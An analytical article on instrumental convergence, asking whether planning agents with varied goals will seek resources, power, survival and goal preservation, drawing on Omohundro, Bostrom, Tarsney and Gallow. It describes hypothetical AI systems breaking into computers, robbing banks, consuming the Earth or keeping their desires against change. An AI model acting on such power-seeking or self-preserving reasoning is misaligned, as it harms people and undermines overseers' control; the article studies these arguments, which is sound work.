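# Resources as convergent instrumental subgoals in planning agents

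## Planning agents, final goals and shared means

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims will often adopt the same intermediate goals. Gathering resources is the standard example. Money, energy, materials and computing power are useful for so many aims that an observer might expect an agent to collect them whatever its aim is. The idea comes mostly from writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where it supports the worry that a machine with a harmless aim could still do harm in pursuing it. The same reasoning applies to people who save money before they know what they will spend it on.

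The idea that resources are a convergent instrumental subgoal applies to planning agents, which choose actions by predicting their outcomes and how well those outcomes serve a goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system in much the same way and adds that he does not care whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

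A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. (*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) calls it an "end goal".) An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is what an agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. "Wants" here means that the agent picks its actions according to how well they lead to the goal, and doesn't imply feelings. An instrumental goal doesn't need a motive of its own. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, gives the example of airline passengers, who have tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets.

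### A robot and a saw

Researchers often model planning agents with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rules for moving between states, and rewards. A state describes everything the model represents about the world at one moment. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

For example, a robot that gathers firewood might have three states: working by hand, walking to fetch a saw, and working with the saw. Each morning it chooses to work or walk. If it works without the saw, it spends the day working by hand. If it walks, it spends the day on the road and has the saw from the next morning on. These outcomes are certain, but in most MDPs they are probabilistic, so the walk might succeed nine times in ten.

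The reward function gives each state a number for how good it is for the agent. Here that number is how many bundles of firewood the agent gets in a day, which is 1 when working by hand, 0 when on the road, and 3 when working with the saw. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. The two policies worth comparing are "always work by hand" and "fetch the saw, then work".

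To compare them the robot needs a way of weighing today's wood against next week's. A discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further day of delay multiplies a reward. Values near 1 mean a long planning horizon. Over an endless run of days, the two policies are worth

- by hand: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- with the saw: 0 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3γ/(1 − γ)

Fetching the saw is therefore better when γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 for working by hand and 27 for fetching the saw. At γ = 0.2, they are 1.25 and 0.75, so the robot should stay where it is.

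The reward function assigns no value to owning a saw. Firewood is the final goal, and fetching the saw is an instrumental goal because the trip increases the total reward. The same trip would be worthwhile for the same reason if the robot were rewarded for boat planks or metres of cleared path. But if its task were to count the birds at a nest near its workplace, and it could count equally well without a saw, the robot would lose a day of counting and gain nothing from the trip.

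### From Minsky's machine to Bostrom's thesis

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, seems to have seen early how far this could go. He speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs. This story circulates second-hand. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, take it from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The engineer Eric Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, gives a first-hand account of a similar idea, from a conversation in about 1990 with Minsky, who then chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that an infant learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might in the same way come to turn everything in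 the universe into computers.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Proving the hypothesis therefore did not require taking over the Earth's resources, as Minsky's machine might. Minsky's point mostly stands, because he was speculating about what a machine might do if more computing were its best route to a proof and it had no other goals.

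Omohundro (2007) turned such speculation into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008 and is usually cited under that year. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Arbital quotes his reason for the resource drive: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources", where the resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work).

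Omohundro's running example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it acquires subgoals of getting both. Omohundro infers from this that the robot has a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

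The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, although doing so averts trouble for nearly all their other plans. Bostrom paired this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an observer can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goal from its intelligence. The observer could still predict something about the agent by knowing what its designers intended or which human mind it was copied from. Convergent instrumental goals offer a third way to make predictions, which works even when the final goal is unknown.

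Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. The first is that there are several things an agent might aim at such that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this is so for a wide range of final goals and of situations. The second, which he presents as following from the first, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Later writers have tended to keep only the first part in the definition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes three recent formulations, and all three are about what is useful, with no mention of what agents will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise describes a convergent instrumental goal as something useful for a wide range of final goals. The narrower usage is the better one, because it keeps the step from "useful"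 to "pursued" out in the open, where people can argue about it. (How wide the range must be is a further question.)

### Paperclips and a button

The best-known illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible in the region of space and time it could ever affect. Paperclips stand in for any simple, seemingly harmless goal with no upper limit. The AI needs metal for the clips, energy for the factories, and computing power to plan the operation.

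Arbital compares the paperclip maximizer with an agent that only wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. A brick could hold the button down for a while, but the button could wear out or something could knock the brick off. To guard against this, the agent would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain them and repair the button. It therefore wants matter and energy too, even though it has nothing to manufacture. The two agents want very different outcomes, but their plans begin in much the same way.

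The plans are alike only when described in general terms. Both plausibly include "acquire matter and energy", but "acquire matter by mining it with pickaxes" is a much riskier guess, since a capable agent may well know a better method. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing against a very strong chess program. A weaker player cannot predict the program's next move but can still predict who will win. Similarly, the prediction about resources covers a broad class of plans without specifying the particular actions.

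### The argument in four premises

Omohundro and Bostrom argue in continuous prose, but their case for expecting agents to gather resources comes apart into four premises:

1. Resources widen what an agent can bring about.
2. For most final goals, a wider option set is better.
3. The gain exceeds the cost and risk of getting the resources.
4. The agent plans well enough to see this, and acts on it.

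Premise 1 is about the world and doesn't refer to anyone's goals. A resource is, roughly, something an agent can hold and later spend or use. An agent's option set is the set of outcomes, or of probability distributions over outcomes, that it can still bring about. The robot's option set includes days with three bundles of firewood only if it has the saw. Bostrom points out that how much a resource widens the set depends on technology. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, but a less advanced agent may be unable to use most of them. Every later conclusion needs Premise 1, because without it there would be no reason to single out resources from the other things an agent could collect.

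The second premise has a small piece of mathematics behind it. Call the agent's option set A before it gets the resource and B afterwards, and suppose that B contains everything in A and more. Let U be the score that the agent's goal gives each outcome. Then

max U over B ≥ max U over A,

since the best item in a longer list cannot be worse than the best item in a shorter list that it includes. An agent that chooses well can ignore the new options if they are no good. The inequality is strict, however, only when some new option beats all the old ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the matter the same way: resources are never detrimental in themselves, and they have positive value when the agent's best strategy includes an action that it could not take without them. For the firewood robot that condition holds. For the robot counting birds it fails. So the word "most" does the real work in premise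 2, and anyone who wants to defend it has to find some way of counting goals.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply the usefulness claim, that more resources would help with most final goals if acquiring them had no downside. This is enough to call resource gathering a convergent instrumental goal in the narrow sense, but it doesn't yet show that an agent should gather resources.

The argument needs premise 3 because acquiring resources usually takes time or money. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket is useful in the sense that it would get a traveller to San Francisco, but a $400 ticket would do the same and leave $19,600 for other things. A means therefore has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. The same applies to the firewood robot if the saw is further away. When the walk takes n days, fetching the saw is worth 3γⁿ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this exceeds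 the value of working by hand only if the walk takes ten days or less.

Bostrom thinks the benefits of acquiring resources may or may not justify the effort. Agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into something usable, may often find the effort not worthwhile, and rivals of similar strength complicate the calculation further. At the other extreme, an agent that could build a self-reproducing space probe could gather resources from a large part of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit per star might justify the initial effort. If premise 3 holds for most goals in a given situation, then the best plan for most goals in that situation includes gathering resources, whether or not any agent follows that plan.

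The argument predicts behaviour only if premise 4 holds. Bostrom expects the premise to become more likely to hold as agents become more capable, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. According to Arbital, an AI system can recognise that extra computing power is useful only if it represents itself as a program that achieves more of its goals when it runs on more hardware. Arbital also describes how a system could come to seek computing power without working out why it helps. If programmers add computing power and the system's results improve, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led to the addition. A system that fails premise 4 might therefore still gather resources, but for reasons outside the four-premise argument.

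Even together, the four premises don't establish how many resources an agent will seek. Most people pursue some money, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* observes, but far fewer rob banks for it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. An agent that gathered slightly more than it had and then got on with its task would be fully consistent with the conclusion. To conclude that a machine would consume the planet, as in Minsky's example, one must also assume that extra computing remains worth acquiring at every scale and that nothing in the machine's goal counts against the damage.

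## What makes something a resource

The scope of premise 1 depends on what counts as a resource. The usual examples, such as money and energy, don't settle whether a skill or a strong position on a chessboard also counts. Four conditions are candidates for a definition: an agent can hold a resource over time, having it makes further actions available, it serves many ends, and having more of it never hurts because the agent can leave the surplus unused.

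### Four candidate conditions

For something to be a resource, an agent must be able to keep it between gathering it and using it. The firewood robot's saw meets this condition because the robot still has it the morning after fetching it. Sunlight meets it only once a battery stores it. This condition separates resources from things that merely benefit an agent. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, imagine an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of π. It needs chips, but its most reliable plan may be to ensure that some economy keeps producing and improving them, rather than to acquire the raw materials and factories itself. The AI would then benefit from the economy without holding it.

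To meet the enabling condition, a thing must make some action possible or more likely to work. Whether it does depends on what else the agent has. As Levinstein and Rushing point out, a car is much more useful to someone who wants to get to work on time if that person can drive.

Some things are useful for more purposes than others. A saw helps with firewood, planks and paths, while money helps with far more. To make this difference precise, Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can choose among. In one sense, an agent gains power when its new set contains all the old lotteries and at least one more. In a more demanding sense, it gains power when the set grows in every direction, so that from any old lottery it can now shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. He suggests that money, energy and computing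 power might expand the set in this second way.

Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can choose one to have a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. Extra money raises the chosen outcome's probability to 0.6 and lowers the others to 0.2. An agent that wants only the first outcome gains, and so does an agent that wants only to avoid the third, whose probability falls from 0.25 to 0.2. Every agent gains unless it is indifferent among all three. If the money could raise the probability of only the first outcome, agents that rank that outcome last would gain nothing.

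Economists call the ability to discard unwanted goods at no cost "free disposal." An economics textbook from Macmillan pairs it with the assumption that more of a good is no worse than less. Someone who enjoys the first jelly bean may be sick by the 1,437th, but they don't have to eat the extra beans if they can save, trade or give them away.

The effect of free disposal is easy to write down. Let V(H) be the value to an agent of being stuck with everything in a collection H. If the agent can throw things away for nothing, what matters is the best part of the collection:

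V*(H) = max V(S) over all S contained in H.

A larger collection contains every part of a smaller one, so V* can never fall as H grows, for any V. Suppose somebody gives the firewood robot, which already has its saw, a generator so heavy that carrying it cuts the robot's daily output from three bundles of wood to two. If the robot can leave the generator beside the path, the gift does no harm. If getting rid of it takes a whole day of hauling, then at γ = 0.9 the robot's best plan is to spend that day, which gives a value of 27, compared with 20 for carrying the generator forever and 30 for never having received it.

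Many ordinary possessions are hard to get rid of. The encyclopedia article *Free disposal* lists an old car that costs money to move, land with a structure that the new owner may have to demolish, and shares in a firm whose debts the owner must pay before getting out. Players in losing chess face a similar restriction, since they win by getting rid of all their pieces but can't simply take them off the board.

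### Permitting an action now, or shaping the long run

Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat a resource as anything that makes actions possible. In their model, an agent divides a pool of resources among the regions of a small universe, and the actions it can take in each region depend on the resources it allocates there. The pool can include more than matter and energy. For example, a technology can be represented as an item that an agent needs in order to turn ore and fuel into steel.

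Their model also has free disposal in its bookkeeping. From one step to the next,

new pool = (old pool − what the agent allocated) ∪ what the regions return.

Resources the agent leaves unallocated carry over without decaying or needing protection. The agent's score depends only on the states of the regions, so keeping unused resources doesn't lower it. The conclusion that resources are never detrimental depends on these two features.

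A different suggestion is that people call things resources because those things govern what an agent can do in the long run. In a long strategy game, a player can eventually move units anywhere on the map, and can tear down buildings and put them up elsewhere. Where everything stands now therefore has little effect on what the player can do much later, whereas the player's stock of resources has a large one. (The same thought suggests that a planner looking far ahead could ignore most other details.)

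Money, energy and most technology are resources on both accounts, but the accounts differ on things that matter only briefly. A bus ticket valid until midnight is a resource on the first account because it permits an action, but not on the second, long-run account, because it makes no difference to next year. The accounts also differ on lasting circumstances that nobody holds. A mild climate affects what a farmer can do for decades, but the farmer can't store, spend or trade it. The long-run account would count every lasting piece of good fortune as a resource unless it also required that a resource be something an agent can hold.

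The permission account with a holding condition is the better definition. Under it, the bus ticket is a short-lived resource, and the planning horizon is a separate question. The long-run account is more useful for guessing which resources a patient agent will gather.

### Information, skill, position and survival

Information comes close to being a resource. An agent can store it, and it makes better plans available. An ideal agent can also ignore it, which amounts to free disposal. Tarsney connects this to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, according to which free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can still do whatever it would have done without the information. But using information doesn't use it up. A robot that burns a litre of fuel on one errand can't burn it on the next, but it can use the same map for both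 errands, and it can give away a copy and keep the original. Techniques are a borderline case. Benson-Tilsen and Soares group them with other resources, which is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that one agent's having a technique deprives another of it.

A skill is part of the agent, so a pianist can sell an evening of her time but can't pay a debt by handing over her ability to play. A good position isn't portable either. In chess, controlling the centre prepares a player for many possible replies, but the player can't save that control for the next game because it depends on where the pieces stand in this one. Its value also depends on who is playing.

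An agent must survive to hold anything. Tarsney argues that a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from doing nothing, and that a living agent could, with some idealisation, choose that lottery too. Survival therefore widens the option set much as a resource does, but an agent can't stock up on it or spend some of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent death only crudely, as some region entering a state after which the agent's actions have no effect.

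### Three meanings of power

Power is the notion that writers most often run together with resources, partly because the word has several meanings. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish three:

- Resource control power is the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. The President of the United States has a great deal of it. Control of all the iron on Earth would count, but control of one of Jupiter's moons would not.
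- Goal robust power is being well placed to reach one particular goal even if circumstances change. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, that person has more of it.
- Goal agnostic power is being well placed to reach a wide variety of goals. It depends on the observer, who doesn't know what the agent wants and asks how likely the agent is to get it. (The formal measure POWER is a relative of this notion.)

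In the airport case, the cash is the resource, and the power is the traveller's ability to change plans when the bus breaks down. Someone can have one without the other. Money is useful for many goals, but not especially for becoming a Catholic monk. The presidency brings enormous control over resources, but it would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Levinstein and Rushing guess that the overwhelming majority of people would accept an easy $10 million, but that many would try to avoid becoming president.

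They conclude that an agent with a distant goal will generally seek goal-robust power, but that it is much less clear whether it will seek control of the resources people depend on. This distinction matters for the argument that seeking resources makes an agent dangerous, because even if money or iron would help an agent cope with surprises, controlling the supply may not be its best plan.

### Hard cases

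Money that expires fails the holding condition only for agents that can't spend it in time. Suppose the firewood robot has a saw voucher that expires after five days. The robot can use it if the shop is three days away, but not if the shop is seven days away. The same voucher can therefore be a resource for one agent but not for another that is farther from the shop.

Free disposal fails when a stockpile attracts thieves. Omohundro predicts that if others have resources, advanced systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". If so, an agent that leaves its gold unspent will still attract thieves, and it has to pay for walls and guards or risk losing more than the gold. Throwing the gold away would help only if the thieves found out in time.

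A negotiator can gain by giving up options. If a buyer would pay up to $200 for a bicycle and the seller would accept anything above $80, he may hold out for $180 if he can see that she has $200 with her. If he can see that she has only $100, he must choose between $100 and no sale, so she does better by leaving the other $100 at home.

This case also violates free disposal, because she can't cancel the effect of the second $100 just by not offering it. With $200 she has more actions, such as offering $150, but she may have lost the outcome she liked best, a sale at $100. Having more actions therefore doesn't always widen the option set. The rule that extra options can't lower the best attainable value holds only if every old option stays available on terms no worse than before.

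An asset that is useful for only one goal, such as a key to a single archive, fails only the breadth condition, because its owner can hold it, it opens a door, and keeping it does no harm. Trade can sometimes make such an asset useful for other goals. A rare stamp is no use for building a house, but the money from selling it is. Levinstein and Rushing describe a doctorate in finance as useful for making money but useless for landing a role in a Hollywood film, and a doctorate can't be resold. The number of goals an asset serves therefore depends partly on what others will give for it.

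### Is premise 1 true by definition?

A resource is something an agent can hold and later spend or use, and that adds to the actions it can take. Whether a resource is useful for many goals, and whether the agent can freely dispose of it, are better checked for each thing and setting than built into the definition. If "resource" meant something useful for many goals, the claim that resources are useful for many goals would be true by definition.

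Free disposal raises the same problem for premise 1. The definition guarantees new actions, but the premise also requires that the agent can still reach the outcomes it could reach before. If free disposal is part of the definition, this follows, because the agent can set the resource aside and act as if it had never had it. Premise 1 is then nearly true by definition, and the question becomes whether money or energy counts as a resource in a given case. If free disposal is not part of the definition, premise 1 is an empirical claim about money, energy, materials and computing power, and the bicycle buyer is a counterexample to its universal form. Omohundro words his version as an empirical generalisation about what most goals require.

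Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions of "power" make the thesis trivially true. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, more power is bound to be valuable, but so are cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena, and this is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to pursue either. If "power" means having more options, the claim is no longer a tautology, but it may be false. Choosing among more options takes more deliberation, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list, and having more options than other people can cause resentment.

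Tarsney proved that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a strictly larger set of lotteries, and almost certain to choose one that is larger in every direction. He quotes the complaint about triviality and grants that these results are elementary, but thinks they matter for two reasons.

One of Tarsney's reasons is that the results bear on what an agent would give up or risk. In the example with three outcomes, an agent that wants only the first would accept up to a one-in-six chance of ending up with nothing of value to raise its prospects from 0.5 to 0.6, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. The agent that wants only to avoid the third outcome would accept up to a one-in-sixteen risk of it. Tarsney's other reason is that the results cover more specific claims about survival, information and, more tenuously, resources.

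Tarsney's reply deals with the candles fairly well. Candles add a few possible outcomes, but they don't help an agent make whatever it happens to want more likely. Money comes much closer, because of how economies work, not how anyone defines the word. But he concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face options that his two relations can rank, since most actions close off some possibilities as they open others. He also says that treating generic resources as useful for any end takes "quite a bit of idealization".

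Gallow's objection therefore applies to anyone who includes "cost-free" in the definition of a resource and then draws conclusions about what machines will do. Premise 1 avoids the objection only if it is read as a claim that could be false. The premise is very probably true for an agent that can store money or energy cheaply and out of sight, but less certain when other agents can see what the agent has and change their behaviour in response.

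## How many goals must agree before a means counts as shared

Premise 2, that a wider option set is better for most final goals, requires some way of counting goals. Tarsney and Gallow both imagine an agent with a randomly chosen goal and ask how likely the agent is to choose a given means. They reach different conclusions about resources, largely because they choose the goals differently and compare different things.

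### Decision trees and random goals

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines the branch with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy fixes what the agent does at each choice, possibly by tossing a coin, and produces one of the lotteries in the agent's option set. With three outcomes, one can draw the option set as a region inside a triangle, where each corner represents getting one of the outcomes for certain. The region has no holes or dents, because an agent that can have either of two lotteries can also toss a coin between them.

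The agent's goal gives every outcome a utility, a score between 0 and 1. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the lottery with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Tarsney admits that this is a substantive assumption, but it concerns how the agent pursues its goal and does not limit what the goal is. The agent values each branch by the best lottery available on it.

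To model an observer who knows nothing about the goal, he draws the utilities at random from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric: swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability of the whole assignment unchanged, so the distribution has no favourites.
- It is regular: every region of possible utility assignments, however small, has some probability, so the observer rules nothing out in advance.
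- It is almost surely non-uniform: there is zero probability that all outcomes get the same utility. An agent that is indifferent to everything has, in effect, no goal.

Many distributions meet these conditions. Suppose an agent chooses between two branches, tossing a coin if they are equally good. A means is weakly convergent if, under every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to take the branch with more of it as the other branch. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely than not to take that branch, however slightly, and absolutely convergent if the agent always takes it with probability 1.

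### Four ways to have more power

The means that Tarsney studies is power, understood as a larger option set. He proves a result for each of four senses of "larger".

| Proposition | The larger option set contains | A random agent picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything in the smaller set, and more | more often than not |
| 2 | the smaller set, with room to spare on every side | with probability 1 |
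| 3 | a relabelled copy of the smaller set, and more | at least half the time |
| 4 | a relabelled copy, with room to spare on every side | more often than not |

For Proposition 1, suppose one door leads to a machine that serves tea or coffee, and another leads to a machine that serves tea, coffee or cocoa. An agent that likes cocoa best takes the second door. Any other agent finds the doors equally good and picks either with equal probability. If no two drinks tie, cocoa is the favourite a third of the time, so an agent takes the second door with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

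The general proof works the same way. If the larger set has a lottery that the smaller one lacks, then some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions do too, and regularity guarantees that these goals together have positive probability. Agents with these goals strictly prefer the larger set, and no agent strictly prefers the smaller one.

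Proposition 2 is the strongest result. Its proof starts with the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set. If the agent prefers one outcome to another, moving a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one gives a lottery with higher expected utility. This new lottery lies in the larger set, because that set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. The argument works whichever outcomes the agent prefers, so it covers every agent that doesn't value all outcomes equally.

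An all-purpose resource such as money fits this case if it improves an agent's chances at whatever the agent attempts. A person could spend the same money on founding a museum, fighting a lawsuit or breeding orchids, and success in each is uncertain enough for money to help.

However, the fit requires several idealisations. The agent's favourite lottery must leave some probability that can be shifted, so Proposition 2 doesn't apply if the agent could already guarantee any outcome. An agent that wants tea and can already guarantee getting it gains nothing from more money. The resource must also help with every outcome, including the agent staying poor. And the agent must be able to get the resource without losing anything it could have done before. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources delays the milk, so the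 branch with more resources no longer contains the outcome "milk at the earliest possible moment" and isn't larger in the required sense.

Most real choices close something off in this way. Tarsney therefore looks for a looser comparison, which considers how much control an agent has and ignores which outcomes it has control over. A door to tea, coffee or cocoa would then give more power than a door to milk alone, even though there is no milk behind it. He makes this precise by letting outcomes swap labels and asking whether one option set contains a relabelled copy of the other. (Alexander Turner and colleagues use the same device in their theorems about Markov decision processes.)

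By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer an option set to its relabelled copy as the other way round. Adding lotteries to the copy can only make it more attractive, so the agent prefers the larger set at least half the time (Proposition 3), but not necessarily more often. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so the lower branch contains a copy of the upper branch plus an extra lottery. Compared with the upper lottery, both lower lotteries only shift probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. Agents that prefer outcome 1 therefore go up, and agents that prefer outcome 2 go down. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway, so the two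 choices remain equally likely.

This tie breaks when one branch lets the agent adjust its lottery slightly in any direction. Suppose the first branch offers only the lottery (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), while the second offers every lottery close to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). An agent that cares only about outcome 1 still takes the first branch, so the preference for more power isn't absolute. But an agent that very slightly prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and dislikes outcome 3, changes its choice. It would take the first branch if the second offered only (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Since it can pick a nearby lottery, it takes the second branch and moves a little probability away from outcome 3, which is worth more to it than the small advantage of outcome 1 over outcome 2. No agent changes its choice in the opposite direction, so agents choose the second branch more than half the time. Proposition 4 generalises this result.

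### Two branches that no ranking can order

All four senses of "larger" leave many pairs of option sets unranked. Tarsney proves that this gap can't be filled: no ranking that covers every pair can also predict what a random agent is likelier to choose. With four outcomes, his proof compares these two branches:

- Remove: the agent strikes out any one outcome, and each of the other three gets probability 1/3.
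- Raise: the agent raises any one outcome to probability 1/2, and each of the other three gets 1/6.

The better branch depends on how the agent's utilities are spread out.

| The agent's utilities | Remove | Raise |
|---|---|---|
| three outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| one outcome at 1, three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| two outcomes at 1, two at 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Tarsney calls the agent in the first row "easy to please". It dislikes only one outcome, so it wants protection from that outcome. The agent in the second row is "hard to please" and wants a better chance at the one thing it likes. If u₁ to u₄ are an agent's utilities from best to worst, then

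value of Remove − value of Raise = (u₂ + u₃ − u₁ − u₄)/6.

Remove is therefore better exactly when the two middling outcomes together are worth more than the best and worst together. Knowing that the distribution is symmetric, regular and non-uniform isn't enough to determine how often that happens. Such a distribution can consist almost entirely of agents that are easy to please, in which case Remove is almost always better, or of agents that are hard to please, in which case it is almost always worse.

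A numerical measure of power doesn't help. Tarsney considers one that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give each set, and averages these probabilities. Both branches score 31/48, yet agents could overwhelmingly prefer either one, depending on the distribution.

This matters for choices between different kinds of advantage, such as a bunker that protects against one disaster and a laboratory that improves the chances of one discovery. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal can't say which of the two the agent will probably want. The comparison between more money and less isn't affected, provided that the extra money widens the option set.

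### Gallow's random desires

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has randomly selected desires, and asks whether rationality alone makes some of her choices more likely than others. Her desires assign each "world", a complete way things might turn out, a number for how much she likes it. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, that a world's number is as likely to fall a given distance above this average as below it, and that learning how much Sia likes some worlds provides no information about how much she likes others. Tarsney makes neither of the last two assumptions.

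Gallow also describes outcomes in more detail. He mostly considers what he calls grand-world decisions, in which every world records the act Sia chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world. He thinks this suits real agents, because an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might mind time spent on anything else. But with outcomes this detailed, one branch can never contain another branch's lotteries, and no branch gives the agent control over every outcome. Only the third of Tarsney's four propositions, which has the weakest conclusion, can then apply.

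Gallow's central result is that, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each distributed symmetrically around the same average, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. This is true even if only one of the acts gathers resources.

With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely to be chosen than others, and Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities an act gives to each world. The measure is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds. Suppose Sia can have one world for certain, another world for certain, or a coin toss between two more, and that the strength of her desire for each world is drawn from the same bell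 curve. She chooses the coin toss about 30% of the time and each certain act about 35% of the time. The value of the coin toss is the average of two worlds' values, so it is less likely to be extreme, and an act usually needs a high value to be chosen.

Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change her desires so that she will certainly choose *a*. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she likes better. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, she is comparing one world in which they change with the better of two worlds in which they don't. If the values of the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the general claim that instrumental rationality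 requires agents to preserve their goals.

The bias most relevant to resources is towards acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are five prizes and she must take the last one if she gets that far. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best, which happens one time in five, so she waits four times in five. The result here is the same whether she commits to a full plan at the start or decides each day while predicting her later choices.

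### Why Gallow denies that this is power-seeking

Waiting for a better prize looks much like keeping one's options open, which resources are supposed to help with. Gallow nevertheless concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. He sees no general reason why gathering resources should leave less to chance. He thinks Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own mind, since she can't foresee what a smarter version of herself would do. It is also unclear whether getting rid of humans would make her plans more predictable, because doing so would depend on how humans responded.

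He also distinguishes allowing more choices from guaranteeing them. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin by playing, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play. A bias towards plans that allow later choices is therefore not a bias towards survival.

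The roulette example works because the safe option ends the game, so staying alive brings no further choices. In most situations an agent must stay alive to choose anything, so the same bias favours survival. The example refutes the claim that the bias favours survival in every situation, but few defenders of instrumental convergence need a claim that strong.

Gallow adds that an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Likewise, a small tilt towards one act among thousands gives little reason to expect that act. Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The two claims are compatible because Gallow's is about a single act among very many, while Tarsney's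 is about a broad class of behaviour.

### Single plans and first steps

A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, the online draft of Gallow's paper, made a similar distinction between one plan and a class of plans. Nearly all the best plans may begin with the same step, even if any two complete plans are equally likely to win. For example, a plan that improves technology and then makes a million particular changes to the world may be no likelier to win than a plan that makes a million small changes without the technology. This leaves open whether the winning plan begins by improving technology, and the argument for gathering resources is about that first step.

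Gallow replied in the discussion that he had no idea how the reader's example would turn out. More plans may begin with the technology, which favours it, but their results may be less predictable, which counts against it. The reader then adjusted the example so that the technology makes each later change ten times as large without making more changes available. Neither bias Gallow mentioned should then apply, but the reader still expected most agents to want the technology.

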